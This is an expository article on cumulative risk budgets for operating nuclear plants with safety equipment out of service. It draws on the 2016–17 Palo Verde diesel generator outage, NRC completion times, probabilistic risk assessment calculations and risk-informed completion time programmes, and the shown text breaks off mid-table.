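# Cumulative risk budgets for operating with safety measures degraded

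## Why plants and services sometimes run with a safety system out of action

A cumulative risk budget caps the extra accident risk that an operation may take on, over a set period such as a year, by running while some of its safety measures are missing or weakened. A safety measure is any equipment, software or procedure meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm, and running without one is called degraded operation. The method is most developed in the regulation of nuclear power plants, where most of its vocabulary comes from. Airlines, online services and the companies that operate AI systems have a similar problem, because their safety measures also break or need maintenance and someone has to decide whether to keep operating in the meantime.

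### One generator out of two

On 15 December 2016, workers at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona started one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators for a scheduled test while the reactor was at full power. The engine tripped 54 minutes later because a connecting rod had broken, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspection report, *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017). The reactor's licence allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of service, and the NRC extended that first to 21 days and then to 62. The unit ran for 57 days with one generator out of service, according to *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup* (Randazzo, 2017).

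In *Palo Verde* (2017), a critical account of the case, David Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, explains when the diesels are needed. A running unit draws power from its own main generator. If the unit stops, it draws power from the grid. If the grid is also down, the diesels start and power the pumps and other emergency equipment that protect the reactor core. Either diesel, with the equipment attached to it, is enough to handle any accident the plant was designed for, as long as nothing else fails.

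US reactors must have enough of this spare capacity, or redundancy, to withstand the accidents they are designed for even if one component fails at the same time. Engineers call this requirement the single failure criterion. With one diesel disassembled, Unit 3 no longer had that protection for its emergency power. In a 1980 letter to all plant operators, *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion*, the NRC described the time allowed for repairs as "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion".

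Defence in depth is the broader idea of placing several different kinds of protection one behind another: measures to prevent core damage, a containment building in case they fail, and measures to limit the harm if the containment fails too. It is particularly valuable, according to the agency's guide to changing these limits, NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), because it covers failures that nobody has foreseen and so no analysis includes. While the diesel was out, Palo Verde's owner added to the layers with temporary steps, called compensating measures. It brought in three portable generators and an extra pump to supply the steam generators, and it put off discretionary maintenance on the surviving diesel and the switchyard, as Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, told the commissioners'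 staff. The plant also had two separate generators for a total loss of power.

### Reasons for not stopping at once

Standby equipment sits idle, so its faults stay hidden until someone runs it. Palo Verde runs its diesels every month. The crack that broke the connecting rod had been growing since about 2013, and an ultrasonic inspection that October missed it because it was still too small to detect. The December test found the fault while the grid was up, which is the best time to find it. But testing and maintenance often take equipment out of service. Studies from 1979, summarised in NRC's *Item B-61*, attributed between 30 and 80 percent of emergency cooling systems' unavailability to testing, maintenance and permitted outages. Sometimes a test disables more than one machine. Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station's *Licensee Event Report 2017-002-00* (2019) covers two events in which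 a test meant to rule out a shared fault left two diesels inoperable at the same time.

A rule that the plant must shut down whenever a safety system is out of action would discourage the testing and maintenance that keep the equipment reliable, and would push people to hurry. In *Handbook of Methods for Risk-Based Analysis of Technical Specifications*, Samanta, Kim and colleagues point out that too short a limit on how long equipment may be out of service can lead to inadequate repairs or needless shutdowns, both of which carry risk.

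Shutting down a reactor carries risk because radioactive decay in the fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and pumps have to carry that heat away. If some of the equipment that removes this heat is broken, the reactor immediately depends on whatever still works when it shuts down. Mankamo (1993) concluded in *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants* that when these systems have several failures at once, shutting down may be riskier than continuing to run during a normal repair of a day or less. The early requirements for shutdown were based on the assumption that its risk was negligible.

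This argument is good for short repairs but weakens with time. The transition carries a one-time risk, while the risk of running without a safety measure accumulates daily, so an argument that justifies a day's delay does little to justify an eighth week.

Plants also keep running because shutting down costs money. In May 2015 a test wrecked a bearing in one of two diesel generators at Unit 1 of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. The owner asked for 65 days to repair it with the reactor running, learned that the NRC staff meant to refuse, and shut the reactor down on 1 June. It restarted on 29 July, after some eight weeks without output. Money also affects when owners schedule routine maintenance. *Nuclear Leaks* (Lochbaum, 2017) recounts that reactors once stopped every year to refuel, which left plenty of time to service the diesels. Owners then stretched the interval to 18 or 24 months to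 sell more electricity, and moved much of the servicing to periods when the reactor was running. In 2006, Palo Verde's limit for running with one diesel out of service rose from 72 hours to ten days. The justification was that more frequent maintenance makes the diesels more reliable, which Mankamo accepts so long as somebody controls the risk during the downtime. The change may have improved the diesels as well as earning money.

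### Risk as a rate

Engineers need a common measure to weigh these considerations against each other. They usually use the risk rate, which is the expected number of serious accidents per unit of time while the plant is in a given state. Nuclear regulators mainly use two versions. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core. Large early release frequency (LERF) includes only the accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity before the authorities can protect people nearby.

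These figures come from a model called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), because there have been too few accidents to estimate them from past records. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a grid failure, and estimate how often each one happens. They then work out the chance that the safety measures meant to deal with each event will fail, separately or together.

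In a simple example with invented numbers, the grid fails once in 20 years and each of two diesels fails one time in 100 when needed. If the diesels fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the plant loses the grid and both diesels once in 200,000 years. With one diesel out of service, the plant loses all its remaining power from these sources once in 2,000 years. That is a hundredfold increase, although the control room staff would notice no difference on an ordinary day. A real PRA also includes the other generators, the batteries and the operators' actions to estimate how often the core would be damaged.

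The weak point in that sum is the assumption that the engines fail independently. If a shared defect disables both engines one time in 1,000, the pair fails about one time in 900, and the second diesel adds less protection than it seemed to. Engineers call this common cause failure, and Fukushima in 2011 is the standard example. The earthquake cut off grid power and the diesels started as designed, but about 45 minutes later a single tsunami flooded the rooms that housed them.

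When a machine breaks down, its owner first needs to find out whether identical machines have the same fault. At Palo Verde, the owner traced the crack to a misalignment left by the same engine's breakdown in 1986, and found no sign that the station's other five engines shared the problem. At D.C. Cook, the owner could not identify the cause. The NRC staff gave the unknown cause and doubts about Cook's risk model as the main reasons for treating the two requests differently.

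An NRC analyst also estimated the added probability of core damage at Palo Verde, to help decide whether to send inspectors. The estimate was 3.7 in a million, or about 1 in 270,000. The analyst assumed that the diesel had been unfit for the 30 days since it last ran under load and that the failure had a common cause, and did not count the portable generators. The estimate is rough and covers the time before the breakdown rather than the repair, but it can be compared with estimates for other outages at other plants, which a description like "one diesel out" does not allow. The next section shows how to calculate such a probability from a risk rate.

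### The fixed clock

Traditional US regulation does not use any such figure. Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires every reactor licence to include limiting conditions for operation, defined as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". These conditions cover, among other things, the instruments that detect damage to the reactor's cooling circuit and the equipment that must work in the accidents the design allows for. Since 1995 they have also covered anything that experience or a PRA has shown to be significant for public safety. When a plant does not meet a limiting condition, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedial action the licence permits.

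The remedial action usually comes with a deadline, called the completion time or, in older documents, the allowed outage time. A sample entry in NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* gives the operator seven days to restore one inoperable subsystem. A repair within that time avoids a shutdown. Otherwise, the reactor must be in hot standby (chain reaction stopped, coolant still hot) within 6 hours and in cold shutdown within 36 hours. If both halves of a redundant system are out, the usual default under the 1980 letter is far stricter, and requires the common pressurised-water type of reactor to be in hot standby within one hour.

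The time limits, such as 72 hours or seven days, are set in each plant's licence, not in the rule itself, and they came largely from engineering judgement. In a 1983 passage reproduced in NRC's *Risk Management Technical Specifications*, an NRC task group acknowledged that staff had set the times "on a deterministic basis using engineering judgment". This means that the analysts checked whether the plant would survive a fixed list of accidents, without asking how likely each one was. The resulting limits are round numbers, and the 2011 guide still lists 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days as the normal choices, partly because they are easy to schedule and audit.

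Setting limits by judgement has some merit, particularly when the judgement is cautious. According to the agency, the first limits were deliberately short because operating experience was limited. A fixed time limit is also simple, and an operator can apply it without a model. But it has no consistent relation to risk. Mankamo reports that when analysts ran the requirements through PRAs, the risk attached to one could differ from another by orders of magnitude. The same 72-hour outage may matter a great deal for one machine and hardly at all for another.

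### What the clock does not count

A completion time limits the length of each outage but not, by itself, the number of outages. Under the seven-day limit, an operator could remove the subsystem for six days every month and run without it for 72 days a year, while another operator with a single eight-day repair would have to shut down. Samanta and colleagues describe a milder version of this as common practice, in which plants repeatedly entered the same limiting condition for preventive maintenance and, on rolling schedules, could spend a significant part of their operating time in it. The real core damage frequency could then be higher than the one in the plant's PRA.

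The time limit also applies separately to each item that is out of service because, according to the 1980 letter, there are too many possible combinations of outages to write a rule for each. General provisions cover the obvious cases, such as two failures in one redundant system, or a diesel out on one side and a pump on the other. But Samanta and colleagues note that many combinations across different safety systems are still allowed, and that some are likely to occur with so much testing and maintenance under way. Each item can be within its own time limit while the plant as a whole is in a state that nobody has assessed.

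The NRC knew of the first gap. When its staff closed their review of outage times in 1999, they left the possible need for a limit on cumulative outage time to a separate regulation, the Maintenance Rule. That rule requires operators to monitor their equipment against goals they set themselves, and to assess and manage the added risk of maintenance. The rule is a real control, but it does not set a common cap on the year's total.

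The Palo Verde case made the issue public. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC official who oversaw inspectors in the region, filed two formal objections to the extensions. The missing diesel would have started and picked up its load in 40 seconds, whereas the substitutes needed people to connect them and would take at least 20 minutes. That would be too slow if a large pipe broke just as the grid failed. The staff replied that such a pipe break contributed little to the increase in risk. Both claims can be true, and the disagreement is over whether a low probability justifies going without the protection for two months.

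The panel that reviewed the objections was not unanimous. According to Lochbaum's *NRC's Decision Making* (2017), it criticized the owner's risk model for assuming that no other safety equipment would be out for testing or maintenance during the repair, which lowers the risk estimate. The panel also suggested that the agency consider limiting how long any outage could last. Palo Verde has since switched to completion times calculated from risk, which the NRC approved in *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2019).

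Replying to Lochbaum's criticism that September, the NRC (2017) wrote that the question was "not whether the NRC process should allow this, but to what extent". For a single outage, the limit can be a number of days. Limiting a year of outages, which differ in length and affect different equipment, requires a common unit, a running total and a decision about how much degraded operation is acceptable altogether.

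## How the risk of an outage is calculated and added up over a year

US regulators compare outages by how much each one adds to the probability of an accident. An analyst runs the plant's probabilistic risk assessment twice, once with everything working and once with the equipment missing, and multiplies the difference in risk rate by the length of the outage. Because the results are all in the same unit, they can be added up over a year.

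### Seven days without a diesel

In this example, which uses invented figures of a realistic size, a plant has two diesel generators. With everything working, its PRA gives a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation. The analyst then sets one diesel to "failed", which replaces its usual small probability of failing with a certainty, and runs the model again. CDF rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one accident in about 8,300 years. The difference, 10⁻⁴ a year, is the risk increment. Engineers write it Δλ, where λ (lambda) stands for a rate and Δ (delta) for a change.

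The increase is sixfold, rather than hundredfold as in the earlier blackout example, because CDF also includes pipe breaks and other accidents in which the diesels hardly matter, and because batteries or portable generators can prevent core damage during some blackouts.

Seven days are 0.0192 of a year, so the outage risk is 10⁻⁴ × 0.0192 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 520,000. The NRC calls this the incremental conditional core damage probability in Regulatory Guide 1.177, its guide to changing completion times. It is "conditional" because it applies only if the outage happens. The same calculation with LERF gives the added probability of a large early release. If the missing diesel raises this plant's LERF from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, seven days add about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

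### What "failed" means inside the model

A PRA produces a long list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would damage the core. In one, the grid might fail, diesels A and B fail, and the batteries run down before power returns. The model multiplies the frequency of the first event in each set by the probabilities of the others, then adds up the results for the whole list. Setting diesel A to "failed" replaces its failure probability, say 0.01, with 1, so every combination that includes its failure becomes a hundred times more frequent.

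The calculated risk increment may be too small because analysts keep the list manageable by dropping combinations of failures below a cut-off frequency. A combination that was negligible while diesel A worked may matter a great deal when diesel A is out of service. If every listed combination involving the missing equipment lies within a factor of ten of the cut-off, the NRC advises lowering the cut-off and solving the model again.

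The risk increment also depends on why a diesel is out of service. In the earlier example of common cause failure, each diesel had a one in 100 chance of failing, and a defect that disables both had a chance of one in 1,000. If diesel A has broken down, the shared defect may be the cause, and the chance that diesel B fails too is about one in nine. If workers took a healthy diesel A apart for servicing, the chance for diesel B stays near one in 100. Under the NRC's guide, an analyst can drop the shared-cause term for a short service if workers have just tested the other diesel successfully.

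Some PRAs also include the chance that operators restart a failed diesel during a blackout. The analyst has to remove that chance when the diesel is disassembled.

### Why a rate multiplied by a time gives a probability

Strictly, 10⁻⁴ a year multiplied by seven days is an expected number of accidents. To turn it into a probability, suppose that the extra accidents strike at random at the rate Δλ, and divide the outage into very short slices of length h. The chance of getting through one slice without an extra accident is 1 − Δλh. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms, which approaches an exponential as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one extra accident during the outage is what remains:

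P = 1 − exp(−∫ Δλ dt)

The integral adds up the risk increment over the outage. If the increment is constant and the outage lasts for a time d, the integral is x = Δλ × d. The probability, 1 − exp(−x), is close to x − x²/2 for small x, so using x itself overstates it by a fraction of about x/2. For the diesel outage, that fraction is one in a million. The true probability is 0.095 at x = 0.1, but only 0.63 at x = 1. The approximation is conservative, and x is far too small in any nuclear outage for the difference to matter.

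The integral is useful when the risk changes during the outage. Suppose the plant's owner brings in portable generators after two days, and they cut the increment from 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Two days at the higher rate and five at the lower add 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ without the generators. An owner who claims credit for a compensating measure like this in an application to the NRC has to calculate the risk with and without it and explain how it enters the model. The agency also warns against relying too heavily on such measures, since an analyst can easily overestimate how reliably people will carry out a procedure.

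### Weighting by frequency

A single outage risk leaves out how often the outage happens. To get a yearly figure, the analyst multiplies each outage risk by the expected number of such outages per year, f, and adds the results for all the equipment:

Yearly added risk = Σ fᵢ × dᵢ × Δλᵢ

The sign Σ means "add up", and i labels each type of outage. At the example plant, a year might look like this:

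| Type of outage | Outages per year (f) | Length of each (d) | Risk increment per year (Δλ) | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel repair or overhaul | 2 | 7 days | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Diesel out for monthly test | 12 | 5 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Feedwater pump | 4 | 2 days | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cooling-water pump | 6 | 3 days | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

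The feedwater pump adds more than three times as much risk as the cooling-water pump, even though it is out for only eight days and the cooling-water pump is out for 18. A limit on days out of service would count the cooling-water pump's outage as the larger of the two.

The frequency-weighted measure goes back to a handbook that Samanta and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote for the NRC (NUREG/CR-6141, December 1994). Regulatory Guide 1.177 uses the handbook's distinction between the risk of one outage and the yearly risk, and cites it for the details. In the guide's appendix, the NRC first multiplies f by d to get the equipment's unavailability, the fraction of the year it is down, and then enters that fraction into the PRA. For the diesel overhauls, the unavailability is 14 days in 365, or 3.8 percent. Multiplying this by the risk increment gives the figure in the table.

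Any of the three inputs can be wrong. The outage frequency has to include planned work as well as breakdowns. The NRC estimates that equipment may be down for maintenance three to ten times as often as it fails, so counting only failures could miss most of the outages.

The yearly calculation should use a realistic average outage duration, whereas the calculation for a single outage uses the full completion time. There are no data on repair times under a proposed limit, so the NRC's guide lets the analyst assume that the average repair time increases in proportion to the limit. If repairs take one day on average under a three-day limit, they would take two and a third days under a seven-day limit. For planned maintenance, the analyst may assume half the completion time. Both assumptions allow for people using at least some of the extra time.

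The risk increment depends on the baseline. In the NRC's formula for a single outage, the baseline includes the average downtime of all equipment over a year, though an owner may instead use a baseline with nothing down for maintenance. The choice makes little difference for one diesel outage, because using the average baseline reduces the increment only by the fraction of the year the diesel is already out, about 4.5 percent here. It matters much more for a yearly budget. If the baseline already includes the 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ of routine outage risk in the table, only outages beyond the usual ones count against the budget. The rest of the example uses the baseline with nothing down for maintenance, so routine outages count too.

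### When outages overlap

Simple addition works unless two pieces of equipment in the same cut set are down at the same time. For example, if an accident requires both the diesel and the feedwater pump to fail, and each normally fails one time in 100, taking one out of service makes the accident 100 times more frequent, and taking both out makes it 10,000 times more frequent.

Suppose the example plant's risk increment is 2 × 10⁻³ a year when the diesel and the pump are both out. One day in that state adds 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, more than half of a yearly budget of 10⁻⁵. Adding the separate increases for the diesel and the pump would give only 0.7 × 10⁻⁶, an eighth of the correct figure. The analyst therefore has to treat the overlap as a separate outage, run the PRA with both items failed, and apply the resulting rate to the shared hours.

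Longer completion times make such overlaps more likely, because a machine that is down for longer is more likely to still be down when another fails. According to the NRC, this usually has little effect on the average risk over a year but can raise the risk sharply while the overlap lasts. This is one reason plants recalculate the risk as equipment changes state, and why a yearly total needs a separate limit on momentary risk.

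### How many outages a budget allows

Turning the formula round gives the number of outages that a budget permits. If B is the budget for the year and all the outages are alike, then n × d × Δλ must not exceed B, so:

n = B / (d × Δλ)

With a budget of 10⁻⁵ a year, the example plant can have five seven-day diesel outages, which together use 9.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the tests and the two pumps in the table have already used their shares, about 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ remains, enough for only two of these outages.

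The formula does not distinguish between a few long outages and many short ones with the same total length. Dividing the budget by the risk increment gives a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days. The plant may divide those days in any way, such as one outage of 36 days, five of seven days, 12 of three days or 36 of one day.

Several short outages can carry more risk than one long outage of the same total length, because each time workers take a machine apart and put it back, they may leave a valve in the wrong position or upset the running plant. An analyst can include this as a fixed amount of risk, c, for every outage, which changes the formula to n = B / (c + d × Δλ). With c set at 10⁻⁷, the number of one-day outages allowed falls from 36 to 26, while the number of seven-day outages falls only from five to four. However, a long outage is more likely to overlap with another failure. A plant that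 does four short jobs on the same machine could often reduce risk by combining them, provided that the combined job does not keep the machine out of service much longer than the work requires.

### Good years and bad years

The frequency f is an average, and the actual number of outages varies around it. If breakdowns happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √f. A plant that averages three breakdowns a year will often have one or five.

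The example plant's budget permits five seven-day outages a year. If the plant averages five, its expected risk is just within the limit, but it will have six or more outages in 38 percent of years. With an average of three, it will exceed five in about 8 percent of years, and with an average of two, in fewer than 2 percent. An operator who wants to stay within the budget in most years therefore has to plan for an average well below five.

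The yearly total varies less when it comes from many short outages than from a few long ones. A plant that averages three seven-day outages a year and one that averages seven three-day outages both average 21 days. The first will exceed its allowance of five outages in 8 percent of years, while the second will exceed its allowance of 12 in fewer than 3 percent. Planned maintenance also reduces the variation, since its timing is not random. If one of the three seven-day outages is a scheduled overhaul and the other two are breakdowns, the chance of exceeding five outages falls from 8 to 5 percent.

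These percentages are probably too low for a real plant. Breakdowns come in clusters when identical machines share a fault, or when one fails and workers inspect the others for the same problem. Repairs also vary in length, and a single long one can add more risk than all the others combined. An outage as long as Palo Verde's 57 days would add 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at the example plant, more than one and a half times its annual budget.

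At the end of the year, the operator can replace the forecast with the total risk from the outages that took place. A budget can limit either figure. A limit on the forecast controls how the plant plans its work, while a limit on the actual total also covers outages caused by bad luck or poor maintenance.

### The NRC's limits

The NRC has separate guidelines for the risk added by a single outage and for the lasting effect on a plant's risk. Regulatory Guide 1.177 contains the limits for a single outage. When an owner asks for a permanently longer completion time, the NRC considers the added risk from one outage small if it raises the probability of core damage by less than 10⁻⁶ and the probability of a large early release by less than 10⁻⁷.

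The seven-day diesel outage exceeds both limits. The core damage limit, the stricter of the two here, allows 3.65 days. The owner could therefore keep a standard 72-hour completion time, which adds 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, but could not use these figures to justify a permanent seven-day one. A yearly budget of 10⁻⁵ would allow five such outages, even though each exceeds the guideline for a single outage.

For a one-time extension, the limits are ten times looser, at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, if the owner takes effective compensating measures. At the full risk increment, this would give the example plant 36 days. The NRC took both sets of numbers from the industry's guideline for maintenance work. In that guideline, the lower figures mark the range where ordinary work controls are enough, and the higher ones apply to work that needs extra steps to manage the risk. The numbers are conventions about how closely to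 supervise a job, and nobody calculated them from the harm outages had done.

These figures come from Revision 1, issued in May 2011. The NRC issued Revision 2 in January 2021. In its notice, the NRC described new guidance on defence in depth, changes in terminology and a clearer distinction between temporary and permanent extensions. It did not announce any change to the numerical limits.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers increases in risk from permanent changes to a plant's design or operation. The current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), allows only small increases. An increase in CDF of less than 10⁻⁶ a year counts as very small, and NRC staff will normally consider the change whatever the plant's total CDF. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year, they want evidence that the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ a year. Above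 10⁻⁵, they will not normally consider the change. For LERF, each of these numbers is ten times lower.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveyed regulators and their technical advisers and found that other countries differ in how much added risk they allow. South Korea also rules out changes that add more than 10⁻⁵ a year to CDF, and Mexico uses the American guide. The Czech Republic allows increases of up to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Hungary does not allow any plant change that increases the risk.

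### Why one limit is not enough

The NRC applies both guides to a permanent change because licences do not usually limit the number of outages. At the example plant, a three-day diesel outage adds 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk, which passes the test for a single outage. Twenty such outages in a year would add 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too much for a permanent increase.

An outage can also meet the yearly guideline but exceed the guideline for a single outage. A 30-day outage that occurs once in ten years adds an average risk of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which counts as very small under Regulatory Guide 1.174. But it adds 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ in the month when it happens, eight times the guideline for one outage. The nine years without an outage do not reduce the risk to people living near the plant that month.

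A one-time extension is an exception because it does not change the plant's long-term CDF. The limits on lasting increases therefore do not directly apply, and only the single-outage test remains. This makes sense for one extension, but an owner who received a different one-time extension every year would have a lasting increase in risk that neither test measured, unless somebody added up the risk from each extension.

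The test for a lasting increase is also narrower than a cumulative budget, because it measures only the change from existing practice. Suppose the example plant extends its completion time from three days to seven, and its two diesel outages a year lengthen from an average of 1.5 days to 3.5 days. The increase in risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year. That figure leaves out the risk from the outages the plant was already having. A series of small increases like this could also add up to a large one. The first version of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment In Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), said that owners and reviewers should track the cumulative effect of changes and consider it in each decision.

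Both tests also take place before the new completion time takes effect, using forecasts of how often the plant will use it. If the equipment later performs worse than its targets, the owner has to take the longer completion time into account under its Maintenance Rule programme, and may shorten it again. This is a slower and looser control than a limit on the year's actual total risk.

Owners can make the forecast look better than it is by putting new, more favourable reliability data into the model only for the proposed completion time. The better data may then hide the increase in risk, so the NRC wants the same data used in both of the risk estimates being subtracted.

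The calculation can also make an outage look worse than it is, because it leaves out the risk of shutting the plant down instead. If shutting down and restarting the example plant carried a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it would be safer to keep running during any repair shorter than 1.8 days (5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by the risk increment). The NRC suggests making this comparison when a proposal is close to the limits. It adds that a high shutdown risk does not by itself justify a longer completion time, and that the owner should also look for ways to reduce the risk.

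The agency describes all its numerical limits as approximate and does not accept a change based on PRA results alone. A proposal must also preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins, so an outage that removed the last protection against a rare accident could be unacceptable even if it met every numerical limit above.

### The safety goals behind the limits

The numbers derive from a 1986 policy statement in which the NRC set out how safe a nuclear plant should be. A plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways to generate electricity. The NRC turned this into two health objectives. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer.

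*Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund, shows how the risk limits for people living near a plant are calculated. The average American's risk of dying in an accident was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. For a person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of that, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The corresponding limit for fatal cancer is 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for people within ten miles.

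Checking a plant against these objectives directly requires estimating how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would kill, and each step adds work and uncertainty. The NRC therefore adopted two simpler substitutes, a CDF below 10⁻⁴ a year for the cancer objective and a LERF below 10⁻⁵ a year for the objective on prompt deaths.

The NRC later checked the second of these substitutes using an older study of the Surry plant in Virginia. In the more severe releases, a person nearby would have about a 3 percent chance of early death. Multiplying 0.03 by 10⁻⁵ a year gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is within the objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

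Newer studies estimate much lower death tolls, mainly because large releases now seem unlikely before people nearby have left. For one plant, the chance of an early death given a severe release was 1.5 in a million, which puts the risk more than 20,000 times below the objective. For cancer deaths, EPRI calculates a margin of 70 to 300. It suggests that LERF may no longer be a very meaningful measure for decisions and that regulators could reconsider the goals.

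The power companies would gain from looser limits, but the calculation is straightforward. Its weakness is that the health objectives cover deaths but not evacuation, contaminated land or the loss of homes, which made up much of the harm at Fukushima. A plant could be thousands of times safer than the objective for early deaths requires and still pose a serious risk of making a region uninhabitable.

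In the 2018 guide, the NRC accepts that it could in theory allow larger increases in risk and still protect the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy that stays well inside the goals because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

The limits on outages are fractions of these substitutes. A lasting increase of 10⁻⁵ a year, the most the NRC will normally consider, is a tenth of the CDF objective. An outage risk of 10⁻⁶ is a hundredth of the accident probability that a plant exactly at the objective would accumulate in a year. These fractions are round numbers that the agency judged to be small, and no calculation shows that they are the correct ones. Unlike a round number of days, however, they represent the same risk for every piece of equipment.

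How small these risks look depends on the limit for core damage frequency (CDF) they are compared with. Gordon and colleagues found that 10⁻⁵ a year is a common international benchmark for CDF, which many countries apply to new plants. The example plant's CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ comfortably meets the American objective, but it is twice Finland's objective for existing plants and 20 times the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶. A budget of 10⁻⁵ for outages alone would be ten times the total CDF that the Dutch limit allows.

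The limits also apply to one reactor at a time. If each of 100 reactors used its full budget of 10⁻⁵ a year, outages would add one expected core damage accident every 1,000 years across the fleet. Gordon and colleagues report that regulators are still working out how to combine the risks of several reactors, even those on the same site.

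## How nuclear plants run a live risk limit

The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.177 apply to outages that an owner describes to the NRC in advance. Under a programme that the agency first approved in 2007, a plant can instead calculate a time limit while the equipment is out, taking account of what else is broken or under maintenance that day. In 2006 NRC staff described the idea to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert panel that advises the agency, as "probably the most aggressive" of a set of proposals for basing licence conditions on risk.

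The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published the method in a guideline called NEI 06-09-A. A plant adopts it by asking the NRC to amend its licence, usually with standard wording called TSTF-505. The wording is named after the Technical Specifications Task Force, which groups of reactor owners run jointly. The method produces a risk-informed completion time, which is a calculated time that the plant may use once the fixed one has run out.

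### From the breakdown to the deadline

Suppose a diesel at the example plant fails and the licence allows 72 hours to repair it. The plant needs the programme only if the repair will take longer than that, and it then has to calculate a new limit before the 72 hours are up. To do this, it runs its PRA with the diesel set to "failed" and everything else set to its actual state.

The calculated time ends when the outage risk, counted from the start of the outage, reaches 10⁻⁵ for core damage or 10⁻⁶ for a large early release. With a risk increment of 10⁻⁴ a year, the diesel outage would reach the core damage limit after 36.5 days and the release limit after about 61. But no calculated time may exceed 30 days, so the plant has until day 30, when the outage risk will be 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the diesel is still broken then, the operators must shut the reactor down on the same schedule as if the ordinary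 completion time had expired.

The 30-day maximum shortens the diesel's allowed outage by less than a week, but it matters more for equipment with a small risk increment. The example plant's cooling-water pump adds only 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so on risk alone the plant could run without it for six months. The maximum also protects against errors in the PRA. A 30-day pump outage would stay within 10⁻⁵ even if the pump's true risk increment were six times the estimate. A diesel outage of the same length would exceed 10⁻⁵ if the diesel's true increment were more than about 1.2 times its estimate.

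A lower threshold, set at a tenth of each risk limit, applies before the deadline. Once the outage risk for core damage passes 10⁻⁶, or the operators expect it to, they must take compensating measures, which the programme calls risk management actions. The diesel outage reaches this point after 3.65 days, less than a day after the ordinary completion time ends. An earlier draft of the guideline let plants wait until the total had reached the threshold. The NRC pointed out that, under that draft, a plant with a calculated time of 30 days could go three days before it had to do anything. For planned work that will pass the threshold, the approved version requires the measures at the earliest appropriate time.

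The measures are mostly ordinary precautions. For a diesel outage, Thadani, in *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2*, suggests checking the state of the grid before planned work begins and postponing maintenance in the switchyard. The plant should also consider avoiding work on the pumps needed in a blackout and the equipment attached to the working diesels, and calling the grid's dispatcher from time to time. Most of these steps make a second problem less likely during the repair, but do little for the plant if the grid fails anyway.

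### When something else breaks

The calculated time limit changes with the state of the plant. Under the licence wording in the NRC's model evaluation of TSTF-505, operators who plan to take another machine out of service must work out the new limit first. After an unexpected failure, they have 12 hours to do so, or the ordinary completion time if that is shorter. They do not have to recalculate after a change that lowers the risk, but they will usually want to because the new limit will be longer.

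Suppose a cooling-water pump fails on day 10 of the diesel outage, and the risk increment with both machines out is 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This is more than the sum of the two separate increments, for the reason given earlier about overlapping outages. Each day with both out uses as much of the limit as five days with only the diesel out. Workers return the pump to service two days later.

| Day | Event | Outage risk so far | Risk increment from then on (per year) | New deadline for the diesel |
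|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diesel fails | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Day 30 |
| 10 | Cooling-water pump fails | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Day 15.3 |
| 12 | Pump returns to service | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Day 28.5 |

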